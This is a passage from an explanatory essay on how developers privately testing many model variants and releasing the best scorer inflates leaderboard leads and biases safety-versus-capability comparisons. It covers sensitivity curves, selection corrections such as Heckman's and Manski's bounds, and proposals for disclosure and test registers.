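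The lead a developer needs over a rival rises with the number of variants and falls as the variants become more similar. With 27 variants, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the rival, the lead must be at least 2.77 standard errors if the variants have a correlation of 0.42 with one another, but only 2.31 if that correlation is 0.86. If the variants were identical, the threshold would return to 1.645, because they would all get the same score.

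Outsiders don't know the correlation either, so Yang and Chen report a sensitivity curve, which gives the largest number of hidden variants that the lead can withstand at each assumed correlation. The table shows four points on the curve for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. That model led its nearest rival by 2.61 standard errors.

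| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the lead withstands | After allowing for errors in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is lower because it allows for the fact that selection may also have affected the estimates of the standard error and the correlation with the rival, which the analyst has to make from the winner's own answers. The lead withstands 27 variants only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with this allowance.

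A cruder check doesn't require an estimate of the correlation between variants. A single variant has a 0.45% chance of getting a lead of at least 2.61 standard errors by luck. The chance that at least one of k variants does so is at most k times that, which stays below 5% for up to 11 variants.

The curve depends on the lowest correlation in the family rather than the average. A family of twenty near-copies and one very different variant has a high average correlation, but the different variant still gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

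### Which correlation to use

Yang and Chen trained their own families of variants to see how similar variants in the same family are. In the family of small models described earlier, the errors had a correlation of only 0.40 on GSM8K but 0.94 on MMLU, which has many more questions. This is why the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled but 0.46 on the ranked score.

The difference could change an analyst's verdict. An analyst who used 0.90 for the top model in the table would conclude that its lead could withstand more than 165 hidden variants, whereas using 0.46 gives a limit of between 13 and 17.

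Yang and Chen then treated MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample. A subject that suits one variant usually suits its siblings too, so the subjects supplied most of the noise and MMLU's share of it rose from 9% to 87%. The correlation on the ranked score rose to 0.92. The top model's lead is still not safe, because the same change also raised the model's estimated correlation with its rival and cut the lead to 2.53 standard errors. The lead could then withstand 27 variants only if their correlations were at least 0.86.

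The right choice therefore depends on what one thinks the benchmark is a sample of. This also matters for safety tests, where treating 200 jailbreak prompts built from ten templates as 200 independent questions would probably be wrong.

The training method also changes the correlation. Typical correlations on the ranked score ranged from 0.42 to 0.58 for variants made by ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The typical correlation was 0.81 for variants made by DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These are all small public models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the correlation for their private variants.

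### What the audit of 394 leads found

Hidden variants did not matter for most of the leaderboard, because the leads were too small to be significant even without correcting for them. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads between neighboring models from different developers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 fell short of 1.645, the threshold for a developer that tested only one model.

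That result is less serious than it sounds, because adjacent models in a ranking of 395 are bound to have similar scores. It doesn't suggest that the benchmark fails to separate the best model from the fiftieth. But it does matter when companies advertise first place, because the top two models are adjacent.

Three leads passed the first test. The third-place model's lead, 1.81 standard errors, was no longer supported if its developer had tested as few as three variants. The second-place model's lead, 3.26 standard errors, was still supported if its developer had tested 27 variants, whatever their correlation. Whether the top model's lead was still supported depended on the assumed correlation, as the table shows.

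Yang and Chen also analyzed 135,632 public battles from Arena and found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same developer. Each extra variant therefore gives a developer an almost independent chance of a lucky score. One gap near the top, of 2.47 standard errors, would not remain statistically significant after accounting for selection among 27 variants, but another, of 3.9, would.

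Yang and Chen had no private records from any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They took the figure of 27 from the audit of Arena, so their results are conditional on that figure. A lead that fails the test might still be real, and a failure is not evidence that a developer hid anything.

The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. It doesn't cover a developer that tests three variants, trains three more from the winner, and repeats. Each round builds on the previous round's lucky errors as well as its real improvements, and the number of variants no longer measures how much searching took place. Some of Meta's 27 variants may have been successive versions like these. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard for this situation, called the Ladder, in 2015. It gives a developer a new score only when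 a submission beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, so the developer has less noise to learn from.

### A bound for the safety residual

The sensitivity curve helps judge who is ahead, but an analyst who computes safety residuals needs to know how large the error could be. The earlier case of N equally good variants with independent errors gives a simple upper limit on the average luck, e(N) × s.

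With an error s of 10 Arena points, that limit is 20 points for 27 variants and 25 points for 100. If the analyst uses Arena ratings as the capability score, with a standard deviation of 50 across models and a slope of 0.6, the residual is too low by at most 0.24 or 0.30 on average. Not knowing the number of variants is therefore less of a problem than one might expect, since going from 27 to 100 adds only 0.06. (The limit doesn't cover variants built from earlier scores, or a style that appeals to Arena's voters.)

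Reducing s lowers the limit directly. Yang and Chen cite an estimate by Solomon Messing that testing 27 variants could gain a developer 56 points, and that a better evaluation design could cut that gain to 32. Part of the noise in many evaluations comes from the choice of prompt, settings and AI judge, so averaging over several of each leaves less random variation for a developer to exploit by choosing the best result.

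### Correcting for models that are missing

None of these methods accounts for unreleased variants that are missing from the reference population. Statisticians have three main ways to handle missing cases, but each requires information that AI developers rarely publish.

Heckman's correction, from the 1979 paper on selected samples, works in two steps. The analyst first uses all the variants, released or not, to estimate each one's chance of release from its capability and other known features. This step needs the capability scores of the unreleased variants but not their safety scores. The analyst then adds a term to the safety regression,

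S = a + bC + cλ + v,

where v is what remains unexplained and λ is large for models that had little chance of release. To be exact, if a model's chance of release is Φ(h), then λ is φ(h)/Φ(h), where φ(h) is the height of the normal curve at h.

In the earlier example where developers release the safer half of all variants, h is 0.75C and c is 0.8. A variant with a capability of −1 has a 23% chance of release and a λ of 1.33, so the extra term adds 1.06 to the expected safety of released models at that level. At a capability of 2, the chance is 93% and the term adds only 0.11. Selection raised the released models' average safety by these amounts, and once the regression accounts for them, the slope returns to 0.60.

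That works with perfect data, but it would be unreliable with thirty models. For capabilities between −1 and 2, λ and C have a correlation of −0.99, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of capability from the effect of selection. The analyst needs another variable that affects the chance of release but is unrelated to safety. For a fund, this might be the money flowing into its category, and for a model, whether the company already sold something at the same price.

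Without data on unreleased variants, the analyst has to assume how developers chose which variants to release, and the estimate depends on that assumption. For example, a slope of 0.28 among published models would be correct if developers chose on capability alone, but the true slope could be 0.60 if they chose on safety alone. A few dozen published scores would rarely be enough to tell which assumption is right.

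An analyst can reduce the bias by reweighting the released models, much as pollsters give each young respondent more weight when too few young people answer a survey. If developers released half of their large variants and a tenth of their small ones, the analyst would count each released large model twice and each released small one ten times. These release rates have to come from data on the unreleased variants or from a guess.

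Even with the correct chances of release, reweighting works only if the released small models are representative of all the small ones, which they wouldn't be if the company had released the safest. In the same illustration, all variants with a capability of −1 average −0.60 on safety, while the released ones average +0.46. Counting each released variant 4.4 times, to match its 23% chance of release, leaves their average at +0.46. The analyst could include safety when estimating each variant's chance of release, but that requires the safety scores of the unreleased variants, and anyone who had those could put the variants directly into the regression. A strict safety minimum makes the problem worse, because no released model can represent the variants below it.

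The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds, for which the analyst has to know only what share of variants developers released at each level of capability, and the lowest and highest possible scores. If scores run from 0 to 100, the true average must lie between the average calculated with every missing variant scoring 0 and the average calculated with every missing variant scoring 100.

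Suppose the released weaker models average 60 on a safety test and the released stronger models average 72. The table shows what the averages for all variants could be.

| Share released | Weaker variants | Stronger variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| 90% | 54 to 64 | 64.8 to 74.8 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
| 80% | 48 to 68 | 57.6 to 77.6 | −10.4 to 29.6 |

The analyst can still be sure that the stronger variants are safer on average when a tenth of the variants are missing, but not when a fifth are. The real share missing could easily be larger than a fifth. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives totals for public models and private tests. If none of the private variants had been released, those totals would mean that developers released only about 57% of the models tested on Arena. Developers did release many of the private variants, but they also try variants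 that never reach Arena.

A mild assumption narrows the bounds a lot. If the unreleased variants were on average no safer than the released ones at the same level, but scored at least 40, then releasing 80% would put the difference between 5.6 and 16. It's reasonable to assume that unreleased variants are no safer for harms that companies screen for, but doubtful for sycophancy, since a company that releases whatever its users like best may be holding back the less flattering variants.

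An analyst comparing only two models can avoid most of this by calculating the slope at which their residuals are equal, which is the difference in their safety divided by the difference in their capability. For the strong and weak models compared earlier, whose residuals changed order from one line to the other, that slope is 0.70/1.80, or 0.39. Above it, the weak model has the higher residual. Publishing the 0.39 next to the two residuals would let readers judge whether the slope for all variants is likely to be steeper, and it requires no data on unreleased variants.

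### Publishing every score, or only the count

Disclosure would replace many of these assumptions with data. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests. They also proposed a public limit on private testing, such as three variants per developer at a time.

In the earlier illustration, a limit of three variants instead of 27 would reduce the luck in the winner's score from 11 points to about 5, but it would also reduce the real gain from 25 points to about 11. If the limit applied only to simultaneous tests, a developer could still test 27 variants by testing three in each of nine rounds. This would be worse in one respect than testing them all at once, because the developer could use each round's scores to build the next set.

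Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to list every model it removes, and to remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. The list would help anyone studying survivorship bias. Their example of a fair rule was to remove the lowest-scoring 30% of each group. This would treat the groups more equally, but it would bias any study of only the models still in battles, much as closing bad funds biases studies of only the surviving funds.

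Publishing every score is more useful than limiting the number of variants. With all 27 scores, an analyst can compute their variance and subtract the part due to voting noise to estimate how much the variants really differ. The analyst can then estimate how much of the winner's lead is real and how much is luck. The scores would also provide the capability data required for Heckman's first step, but not the safety scores of the unreleased variants.

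Arena replied that it had designed the policy to stop developers from reporting their highest score from testing, since it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can release whichever variant scored highest. The policy deals with mismatches between the tested and released models, as with Llama 4 Maverick, but it doesn't prevent best-of-N selection.

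According to The Decoder, Arena also argued that private testing is good if it helps developers build models that people prefer, and that each developer can decide how many variants to test. The first argument is right to the extent that testing really improves models. But it only supports allowing private tests, and Arena could allow them while publishing how many there were.

Willison asked for a similar disclosure, a footnote to the top score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the developer didn't ship. The calculation above needs only the number of variants tested and the average and standard deviation of their scores. If a developer objected that individual scores reveal its plans, Arena could publish just these three numbers under the model's name when the model comes out, without describing any variant.

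Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for the number of variants and a record of how they fixed the set of variants before seeing scores, then publish a sensitivity curve with the ranking. They add that a declared number doesn't by itself prove that the developer followed the procedure.

### A register of tests

Clinical trials had a similar problem, because companies could publish the successful ones and withhold the rest. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enroll the first patient, so readers can find trials that began but never produced a paper. Fund registration has a comparable effect, since Evans found some of the closed funds in registration filings.

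A register for AI could list tests more easily than model variants. A fund is a legal entity and a trial has a written plan, but a developer saves many versions of a model in a single training run, and nobody could say which of them count as variants. Before each test, the developer would record the date, the benchmark, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and add the score afterwards. The fingerprint would help to prevent mismatched scores, since anyone with access to the weights could check that the capability and safety results came from the same model. The dates would show whether the developer had built later variants after seeing earlier scores.

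The weak point of a test register is enforcement. Arena could register every private test on its own site, because the votes pass through its systems, but a developer could still run tests on its own computers and leave them out. Clinical trials are harder to hide, since they involve patients, doctors and hospitals. For safety benchmarks, a register would work best if an outside evaluator kept the questions secret, so that nobody could get a score without leaving a record. The evaluator could also hold back half of the questions for the final score.

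Strict disclosure on Arena alone might simply push developers to test elsewhere, where outsiders couldn't count their variants at all.

Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't require developers, or Arena itself, to publish how many variants each developer tried. No developer seems to publish this number routinely. Anthropic has come closest, with some safety reports that describe selected results from unreleased snapshots but don't list every test. It is unclear whether any law in force in 2026 would require a company to disclose the number.
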